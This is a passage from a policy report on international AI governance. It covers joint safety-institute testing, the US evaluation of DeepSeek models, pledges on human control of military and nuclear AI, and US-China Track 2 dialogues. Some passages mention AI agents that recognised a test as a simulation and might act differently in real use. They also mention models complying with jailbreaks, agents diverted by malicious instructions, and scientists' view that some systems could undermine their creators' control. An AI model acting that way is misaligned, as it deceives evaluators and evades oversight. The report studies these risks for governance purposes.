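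The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then examined the combined effect of such differences. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutes agreed on three models, twelve office tasks, an automated grader and the criteria for a good result, but built their testing systems separately. In one task, the agent had to prepare a handover for a new employee from files that also contained a colleague's passwords and health details. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model.

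The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did all of its work correctly, on the six tasks that Singapore designed.

| Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B ranked first for correct work in Singapore's tests and last in South Korea's. It protected data about equally well in both, meeting every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's. The two testing systems differed in several ways that might explain the gap in correct work. For example, the agent in South Korea's system had to use a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's software passed messages between them automatically. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only six tasks.

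### What joint tests can and cannot establish

The exercises have given the members a partly common method. In July 2026 they published their first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which advises testers always to score answers the same way. Testers who want to find the most a model can do may vary the prompts and settings, but should record each change and its effect. Under this rule, the three teams that got different results on SQuAD could all have been right, as long as each explained what it had tried.

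The guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The omitted tests matter most for the risks governments worry about. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members intend to work on agents next.

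Joint tests also show governments roughly how much results normally vary between testers, which may be more useful to them than the scores. Honest laboratories differed by up to nine points on simple question sets and by 23 points on one set of agent tasks. A Chinese developer's score ten points above an American test of the same agent would therefore be little evidence of dishonesty. But a dishonest developer could also exaggerate by ten points without attracting suspicion. Agreeing on methods and sharing code reduces this variation, as it did for GSM8K.

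A joint test cannot show that the model tested is the one in use. The network has mostly chosen models that anyone can download, so each institute could obtain its own copy. With a closed model, the institutes would have to trust the developer about which model they were testing. Even an identical model may behave differently in a product that adds its own filters and instructions.

A test also cannot show that a model lacks an ability. In the third exercise, the agents solved only about one in ten of the harder hacking tasks, but they might have solved more with better tools or in an environment with fewer faults. The output of a few agents also described the setting as a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use. No exercise has measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the members' agreement does not cover that ability.

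### Testing a rival's models unasked

Governments can also test foreign models without asking permission. The United States has done this with Chinese models, most of which anyone can download. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

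Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an independent developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political and CAISI had found no malicious code or hidden access in the models. That is a fair objection to some of the rhetoric, but it does not explain the gap between 94% and 8%.

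DeepSeek had published a milder assessment two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. The company rated the model's safety without DeepSeek's filters as moderate, roughly level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with them. CAISI had run downloaded copies on its own machines, and these do not come with the filters, so both assessments could be accurate.

Testing a rival's public model prevents the developer from supplying a weaker one, as it could for an invited test. But nobody from the other side checks the work. Singapore's score on GSM8K rose by more than six points after its partners looked at its code, whereas DeepSeek had no chance to look for faults in CAISI's tests. CAISI also chose what to measure, including how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Beijing is unlikely to accept that choice as neutral, because CAISI's stated aims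 include countering authoritarian influence.

China cannot test the leading American models as fully in return, because they are closed. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. Chinese researchers can still query models that are on public sale. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed American and Chinese models for risks such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines, though some needed stronger safeguards.

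### Whether to admit China

China has several testing bodies but no close equivalent of CAISI or Britain's institute. The state-backed Shanghai laboratory both builds models and tests them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own safety tests. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that appeared in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the association's main role so far was to represent China in discussions abroad. If the network invited China, it would have to decide which of these bodies to deal with, and whether a laboratory that builds models should help judge them.

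In July 2026, CAICT launched its own International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a UN agency's AI summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that the initiative calls on organisations worldwide to pool their testing abilities and resources. Joining would commit an organisation to little. The initiative would build more trust if participants also exchanged code and transcripts, which is how the network's members found their mistakes.

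Those mistakes support the case for admitting China to the network. Allies needed weeks of shared debugging to agree on the results of a school mathematics test. The United States and China have more reason to doubt each other's results, and they have no regular way to find out whether a disagreement comes from deceit or from a technical error such as a misnamed file. The network already tests models in Mandarin, but no Chinese institute takes part.

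The argument against joint testing is that it can reveal dangerous or sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains expert questions and correct answers, which could themselves help someone make one. Attackers can use a record of successful jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards. Results can also expose national weaknesses, for example if government offices use a model that testers have learned to manipulate. Methods for getting the best performance from a model are sensitive too, because a rival could use them on its own models.

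Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk of cooperation depends on the kind of work. They consider whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together.

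By those standards, much of what the network has done would be safe to do with China. The 2024 exercise used public questions and a public model, and the 2026 guide is a public protocol. Sharing the unpublished French hacking test would be riskier. Canada's institute has proposed a rule that could help separate safe sharing from risky sharing, which UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure". Testers would explain their aims and methods openly but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on weapons and details of jailbreaks. Withholding the questions would also stop developers from training their models on them.

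Selective disclosure limits verification, because a rival cannot fully check a result without seeing the questions. The results that governments most want to verify would also be the hardest to share.

CAISI's stated aims may make Chinese membership politically impossible anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the American and Chinese governments exchange testing protocols directly, as part of the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026. The governments could start by each running the same public tests on the same two downloadable models, one American and one Chinese, and then comparing transcripts. This would show how much of any gap between their published scores comes from method alone, without revealing anything about either country's secret models.

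## Pledges on military AI and human control of nuclear weapons

The safety institutes test civilian models, and the UN's scientific panel is allowed to study only non-military uses of AI. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep foreigners away from their software. Governments have therefore dealt with military AI mostly through promises, most often that humans will stay in control.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

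The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it agree to keep military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", to weigh its risks and benefits, and to minimise accidents and unintended bias, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for ten measures, which include reviewing whether new weapons are lawful, testing them rigorously, training the people who use them, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

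Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries joined the declaration on responsible military use of AI in November 2023, while Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the total at 47. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Officials from 60 countries met in the United States that month, so at least six of the governments attending had not endorsed the declaration. The endorsing states planned three working groups. China, Russia and North Korea had not joined, according to The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*.

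The first version also included a request that states keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed that sentence before other countries joined.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. At the 2023 summit in The Hague, governments agreed on little more than making responsible use a priority. In Seoul the next year, they set out principles on human control and accountability, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also restored the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped.

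| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the declaration that day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published by Dawn. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45. Of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on it.

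REAIM (2026) affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supports risk assessments, robust testing and clear chains of command. Its signatories also encourage states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", which each government judges for itself. They say it is time to start putting the earlier principles into operation.

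RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that this was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed, and doubts that there will be another summit. The American government did endorse another international text on AI the same month, the New Delhi declaration, but that declaration required nothing of its armed forces.

### Talks at the United Nations

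The UN General Assembly took up military AI in December 2024, in resolution 79/239. According to *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025), UN Secretary-General Guterres considered the resolution an important first step towards getting states to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. In a later resolution, 80/58, the Assembly reaffirmed that international law applies to military AI systems from early design to retirement. The UN's disarmament office held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

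One speaker there, Irma Argüello of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, argued that states can cooperate on military AI without trusting each other. Argüello writes in the published remarks, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026), that nuclear cooperation has often rested less on trust than on a shared interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. Argüello proposes a minimal package, including common terms, joint exercises, and contact points for reporting serious incidents, that would not require states to disclose sensitive capabilities.

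Argüello also expects most states to buy military AI, often from companies that can update it remotely. A government in that position may not know exactly what its own system will do, so it cannot reliably reassure its neighbours.

Older talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, an expert group adopted a report by consensus. The group agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for "control and human judgment", and measures to reduce risks.

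Governments gave their views the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China also welcomed it and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

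Austria and its allies wanted the convention's review conference in November to start negotiations on a binding treaty. Instead, the conference gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

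### What the leaders agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the point about nuclear weapons in their published summaries of the meeting.

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China's public agreement was new, and it came two months after China had declined to endorse the Seoul text.

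The Lima sentence covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to it while using AI to detect missiles, interpret the data and recommend a response. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) describes the agreement as one on human control over nuclear command, control and communications, which is broader than what the leaders agreed to.

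The second statement came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the day after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for advanced AI). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent considered the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

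Bessent also described the agreement in much weaker terms, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule that humans must take part in every decision would require a person to approve each shot from a ship's automatic gun. Under the weaker rule, a commander could order an attack and leave the choice of targets to machines. Bessent did not say what counts as major, and being "involved" may require less of a person than being in control.

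The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, presents Xi's call for human control as a proposal about AI in general. The same report mentions an agreement by the two sides to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Xinhua did report agreements when Beijing wanted to publicise them.

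Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that the phrase Xi used had already featured in China's position when Xi met Trump in September. Xi may have repeated this general position in Shenzhen, and the Americans may have understood it as a promise about weapons. The presidents may also have agreed in private on something that Beijing preferred not to announce. China's silence is not a denial, because a short official summary leaves out much of a meeting.

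The 2026 Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 Lima commitment. If American officials think China has broken the Lima commitment, they can quote Beijing's own summary, but they have no comparable Chinese text from Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

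### What counts as human control

In December 2025, the draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the following September's talks on autonomous weapons, the chair had changed this to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that diplomats spent part of those talks arguing about the word order.

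Israel preferred the new word order because the old one could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment earlier, for example when they design a system, plan its mission or switch it on. Greece accepted the change because it thought the text still made clear that humans exercise control. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control a military may need. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural.

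Singapore resisted constant human control, arguing that air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat and that a person probably could not intervene meaningfully in that time. If states required a human decision for each shot, they would have to give up some defences or break the rule.

The ICRC suggested a way around this difficulty. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. A commander could control the effects by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The ICRC wanted these limits to be mandatory, but Canada thought they should depend on the circumstances. In a later statement, also transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said the agreed wording does not require constant human control.

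Governments can truthfully say that humans are in control of a weapon under very different arrangements. An officer might study each target and be able to cancel the strike, or a programmer might set the limits weeks earlier, with nobody watching what the weapon does.

Even a person who approves every strike may have almost no time to find a mistake. Marijan cites reporting that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how typical this was.

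Other states usually cannot see which arrangement a military uses. A drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Miotto (2025) adds in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that experts are unsure how to test whether military AI works as intended, and that states are unlikely to admit its flaws to their adversaries. Turkey insisted that the September report must not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

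### A false alarm

A government could keep its pledge of human control over nuclear weapons and still make a catastrophic mistake. In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals, one uses AI to interpret satellite data, and the system reports that the other has launched missiles. The leader of the country using the AI has about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land.

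Suppose that, in a million days as tense as this one, the rival would attack on 100 of them. The system detects 99 of those attacks but also raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms are real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 9%, even though the system rarely makes mistakes.

The officers check a ground radar that does not depend on the AI. The radar confirms nine in ten real attacks and one in a hundred false alarms. About 89 real attacks and ten false alarms would pass both checks, so a confirmed alarm is about 90% likely to be real. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1%.

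Now suppose an engineer has connected the radar to the same AI system to save time. The system misreads the radar data in the same way it misread the satellite data, so the second report adds no information and the chance of an attack is still 9%. But the officers believe they have two independent sources and tell the leader the chance is 90%, and the leader orders a strike.

A human made that decision, so the government kept the promise that Biden and Xi made and met Bessent's condition that a human take part in launching a major operation. But the leader relied on a machine for nearly everything known about the attack. The wording that the United States adopted for its own forces in 2022 comes closer to addressing this danger because it also covers actions that inform the decision. The government would still have to decide how much checking counts as involvement.

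People can help catch a machine's errors when they have a reason to doubt it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more missiles. The system did not take that into account. An officer whose training and information all come through the same AI may have no such outside knowledge to rely on.

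The rival in the example depends on the warning system for its own survival, so it would want to know how the system works, including how long officers spend on an alert and whether their second source is independent. A military has good reason to hide these details, since an attacker could use them to deceive or overwhelm the system.

### Measures designed for military AI

States cannot inspect each other's software, so some researchers have designed confidence-building measures around what states can observe. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and other vehicles behave near foreign forces, and give governments a way to discuss incidents.

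Crews could watch uncrewed ships for violations, as American and Soviet captains watched each other. If a drone boat repeatedly cut across a warship's bow, the warship's crew could show that it had broken the rule without seeing its source code. Finding out why would be harder. A captain can explain a dangerous turn by radio, but an uncrewed boat may not answer, and its owner may not know at first whether it malfunctioned. The agreement would therefore need a fast way to reach someone who can investigate and, if necessary, recall the boat.

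The Vienna Document of 2011, a successor to the Stockholm rules on military exercises in Europe, already requires states to exchange information about their defence plans. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, suggests that they also report their spending and research on military AI and any new doctrine for using it. Other states could ask questions about these reports and discuss them at the regular seminars on military doctrine.

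The Vienna Document also has a procedure for dangerous military incidents. Miotto gives the example of a surveillance drone that flies into a rival's airspace because its navigation fails, which the rival might take for a hostile act. Under the procedure, the drone's owner would explain the incident through a standing contact point, and the rival could ask for an explanation. This would help most when the owner is honest and can quickly work out what went wrong. A state that deliberately sent a drone into a rival's airspace could also claim that it had malfunctioned.

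The document requires states to show each other new types of major weapons, and Miotto would extend this requirement to weapons that use AI. A host state could demonstrate how an armoured vehicle navigates without revealing its software. But the host would choose the route and the conditions, so visitors would learn more about what the army wants the vehicle to do than about how reliable it is. Miotto considers software inspections too intrusive for states to accept and leaves them out of the proposal.

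States could also share how they test weapons and review their legality. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Marijan proposes updating these reviews to cover whether people can effectively control an AI weapon. A government could describe its method without revealing any weapon's results. Delegates at the UN in 2024 rated sharing good practice in testing among the most acceptable measures. The description would show that a state has a procedure, but other states would still have to trust its claim that officials follow it.

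Since 2023, governments have tried the easiest of these ideas by issuing shared statements of principle, and the states behind the Political Declaration have begun meeting about how to put theirs into practice. OSCE members formally discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document, but they did not update it. Miotto thinks Russia's war against Ukraine makes an update unlikely soon. No rival states appear to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The closest existing arrangement is the US-China incident channel of 2026, which is for serious AI events more generally.

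Cybersecurity, where states also guard their software, has a more encouraging precedent. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members, including Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary measures, such as exchanging their cyber doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. None of the measures required states to disclose their code. Their adoption suggests that rivals can agree on such exchanges when relations are poor, though it does not show how fully states complied.

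### Whether unverifiable pledges are worth making

Critics object that a government planning to automate its forces can promise human control as easily as an honest one, because outsiders cannot detect the lie. The pledge may even do harm if it persuades a rival to stop looking for other evidence of automation.

A legally binding pledge would be more politically damaging to break, which is one reason the ICRC and many governments want a treaty. But a treaty would not make a drone's inner workings easier to inspect, so it would still need rules about visible behaviour or some access to records.

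Defenders reply that some promises need no inspectors because nobody gains by breaking them. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements supports this, since in it a deal can hold without inspections when the gain from cheating is small enough. It is hard to see what a leader would gain by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. On this view, Biden and Xi stated a restraint that each already wanted. Each government learned from the statement that the other shared its view, and officers in both countries could cite it against anyone who proposed automating the decision.

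A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in a first strike, however, might want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, although former officers have said that a human crew still had to approve the launch. The Lima commitment is most reassuring between states that are confident their leaders would survive long enough to decide.

The defence is weaker for the agreement Bessent described. Militaries can gain a lot from speed in ordinary combat, as Singapore's example of air defence shows. Each side would therefore have a reason to reduce the human role if it thought the other was doing so. Romansky writes that some states are unwilling to accept rules because they fear rivals would remain free to exploit AI. In the model's terms, the temptation to cheat is larger, so a deal would need a better chance of detecting cheating.

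This difference helps explain what the United States and China have been willing to sign. In Lima, they publicly agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country wanted to automate. Neither endorsed the broader commitments at A Coruña. The Lima statement is still useful, but it doesn't cover the part of the process where the pressure to automate is greatest.

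A promise about early warning would address that part more directly. For example, each government could commit to keep at least one source of warning data that no AI system processes, and to have officers consult it before they advise the leader. A rival could not easily verify this either. But keeping the promise would slow the warning process somewhat and rule out the mistake in the false-alarm example, and a government could make it without revealing where the sensor is or how it works.

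## Unofficial dialogues between scientists and former officials

Experts from the United States and China had discussed human control of nuclear weapons in private for years before Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima. One of the experts says the leaders could not have agreed without those talks. By 2026 there were many such Track 2 dialogues on AI. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 12 between China and the West.

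### How the talks work

A think tank or university usually organises a Track 2 dialogue and invites academics, company staff, and retired diplomats and officers. In October 2025, for example, a non-profit and a Chinese partner brought former officials and experts to Beijing for four days. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and sets out what they agreed, but it describes the discussions as off the record, so outsiders cannot learn who argued for what.

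Other dialogues publish nothing. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, attended several in China in the summer of 2026. Sacks said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus.

Private foundations often fund these dialogues. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded a long-running one between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, with participants meeting in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

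Ideas from these dialogues reach governments when participants brief officials, publish papers or return to public office. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings delegation, says in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. Governments can adopt an idea or walk away with "total deniability".

Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants in private talks might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own side's AI can do. Arms inspectors pose a similar problem, though participants can choose their topics more freely than inspectors can.

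### The Pugwash precedent

The best-known Track 2 talks began in July 1957, when 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for one two years earlier in a manifesto on nuclear war, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist attended as individuals and talked in private.

In 1962, Pugwash scientists helped with a technical problem that had held up talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviet Union regarded as spies. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would need no foreign staff. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The governments still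 could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

In the 1960s, many Soviet officials thought missile defences were harmless because they only protected people. At unofficial meetings, American scientists argued that each side would answer the other's defences with more missiles. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of these contacts by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds that the scientists helped change minds in Moscow before the Soviet and American governments limited missile defences in 1972. Cost and technical failures also gave both governments reasons to accept limits.

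Pugwash participants sometimes acted as messengers too. In 1967 two French members carried American proposals to North Vietnam, with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, as their link to Washington, but the attempt failed.

Historians have had to treat some of the credit given to the conferences with caution, because participants wrote much of the early history. Soviet authorities approved their country's delegates, so some Western officials dismissed the conferences as propaganda. But Soviet scientists the Kremlin trusted could also take arguments back to it.

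### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) resemble Pugwash most closely. Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the first in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Participants published a statement after each of the first four meetings. Later signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, company researchers, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

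| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation; registration of models above a set level of capability; a third of developers' AI research spending to go to safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
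| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements and institutions; stronger safety guarantees from developers; money for safety and for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Required safety tests and monitoring; red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate; AI that is safe by design |

The scientists put more emphasis on checking in their later statements. In Venice they wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. By the time they met in Shanghai, they thought some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Whether those systems had crossed the Beijing line on deception depends on how much deception counts as crossing it, but the scientists could not have imposed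 a penalty either way.

According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the red lines were presented to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting does not commit the officials to anything.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, the ministers' statement in Seoul named some of the same dangers, including deception and self-copying. The scientists may have influenced the statement, but the ministers could have found these concerns elsewhere.

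### Defining terms

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue deals with AI in national security. Its members met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Edelman, an American participant, says mutual interest has sustained the talks in the absence of trust between the two governments. Ryan Hass, another American participant, describes their progress as jagged, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

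Their most concrete product is a pair of glossaries, for which each team wrote its own definitions. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared in August 2024 and gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The nine terms added in March followed a meeting in Munich, where the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

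Each team kept its own definitions in what China Daily calls a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that comparing the definitions shows where the two sides' views of risk diverge.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team defines a weapon as something used directly to kill enemy forces, destroy their facilities or defend against attack. The broader term "weapons and equipment" also covers technical equipment that supports combat. Software that only recommends targets would probably fit the broader term but not the narrower one. Two governments might therefore both promise to keep humans in control of "AI weapons" but disagree about whether the promise covered that software.

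### From private talks to official policy

Participants cite the Lima statement more readily than any other achievement. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that the leaders' statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at that level.

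The order of events fits this claim, since the experts were discussing military AI well before the leaders met. But Shanahan and Brookings are assessing their own work. Washington had already adopted the principle, so the unofficial talks mattered mainly if they influenced Beijing. According to ChinaTalk, the two governments also discussed nuclear command and control officially in 2024, so Chinese leaders had another way to learn what Washington wanted. The unofficial talks may well have helped, but the public evidence does not show how much.

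Better evidence comes from a case that did not concern AI. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the Americans used Track 2 meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. The two governments then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Beran was describing her own use of such meetings as an official, but she was also about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of them, so she has some interest in their reputation.

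Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. Chen reported for Reuters in September 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Mundie had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the coming official talks. The same source said Washington had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Chen does not say whether Mundie raised that proposal with the Chinese or how they responded to it.

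Later that month the governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up the incident channel. Mundie may have made this easier by finding out what Beijing would accept. But officials were also preparing the talks directly and could have reached the same result without his help.

A Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) says that Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part. The only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a non-profit. The agenda covered AI, political trust and trade. According to Chen, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who attended, wrote that the participants had discussed guardrails for AI. His account does not show whether the meeting affected the agreement a month later.

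### What scientists can settle

Diplomats can decide whether to accept a test, but they cannot settle by negotiation whether it works. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before a system is deployed, and how outsiders can check the system without seeing its weights or trade secrets. Governments would still argue about where to set red lines and whose data to use in the tests.

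The Singapore Consensus shows how much technical agreement is possible. Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and two Tsinghua professors, had drafted a list of research priorities and revised it after participants commented. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

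They also identify "areas of mutual interest", where sharing gives a competitor little advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. One example in AI is a well-defined threshold for unacceptable risk.

A second meeting, held in Singapore in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. No Chinese developer had reviewed the International AI Safety Report published that February, so the meeting added companies whose cooperation any agreement with China would need.

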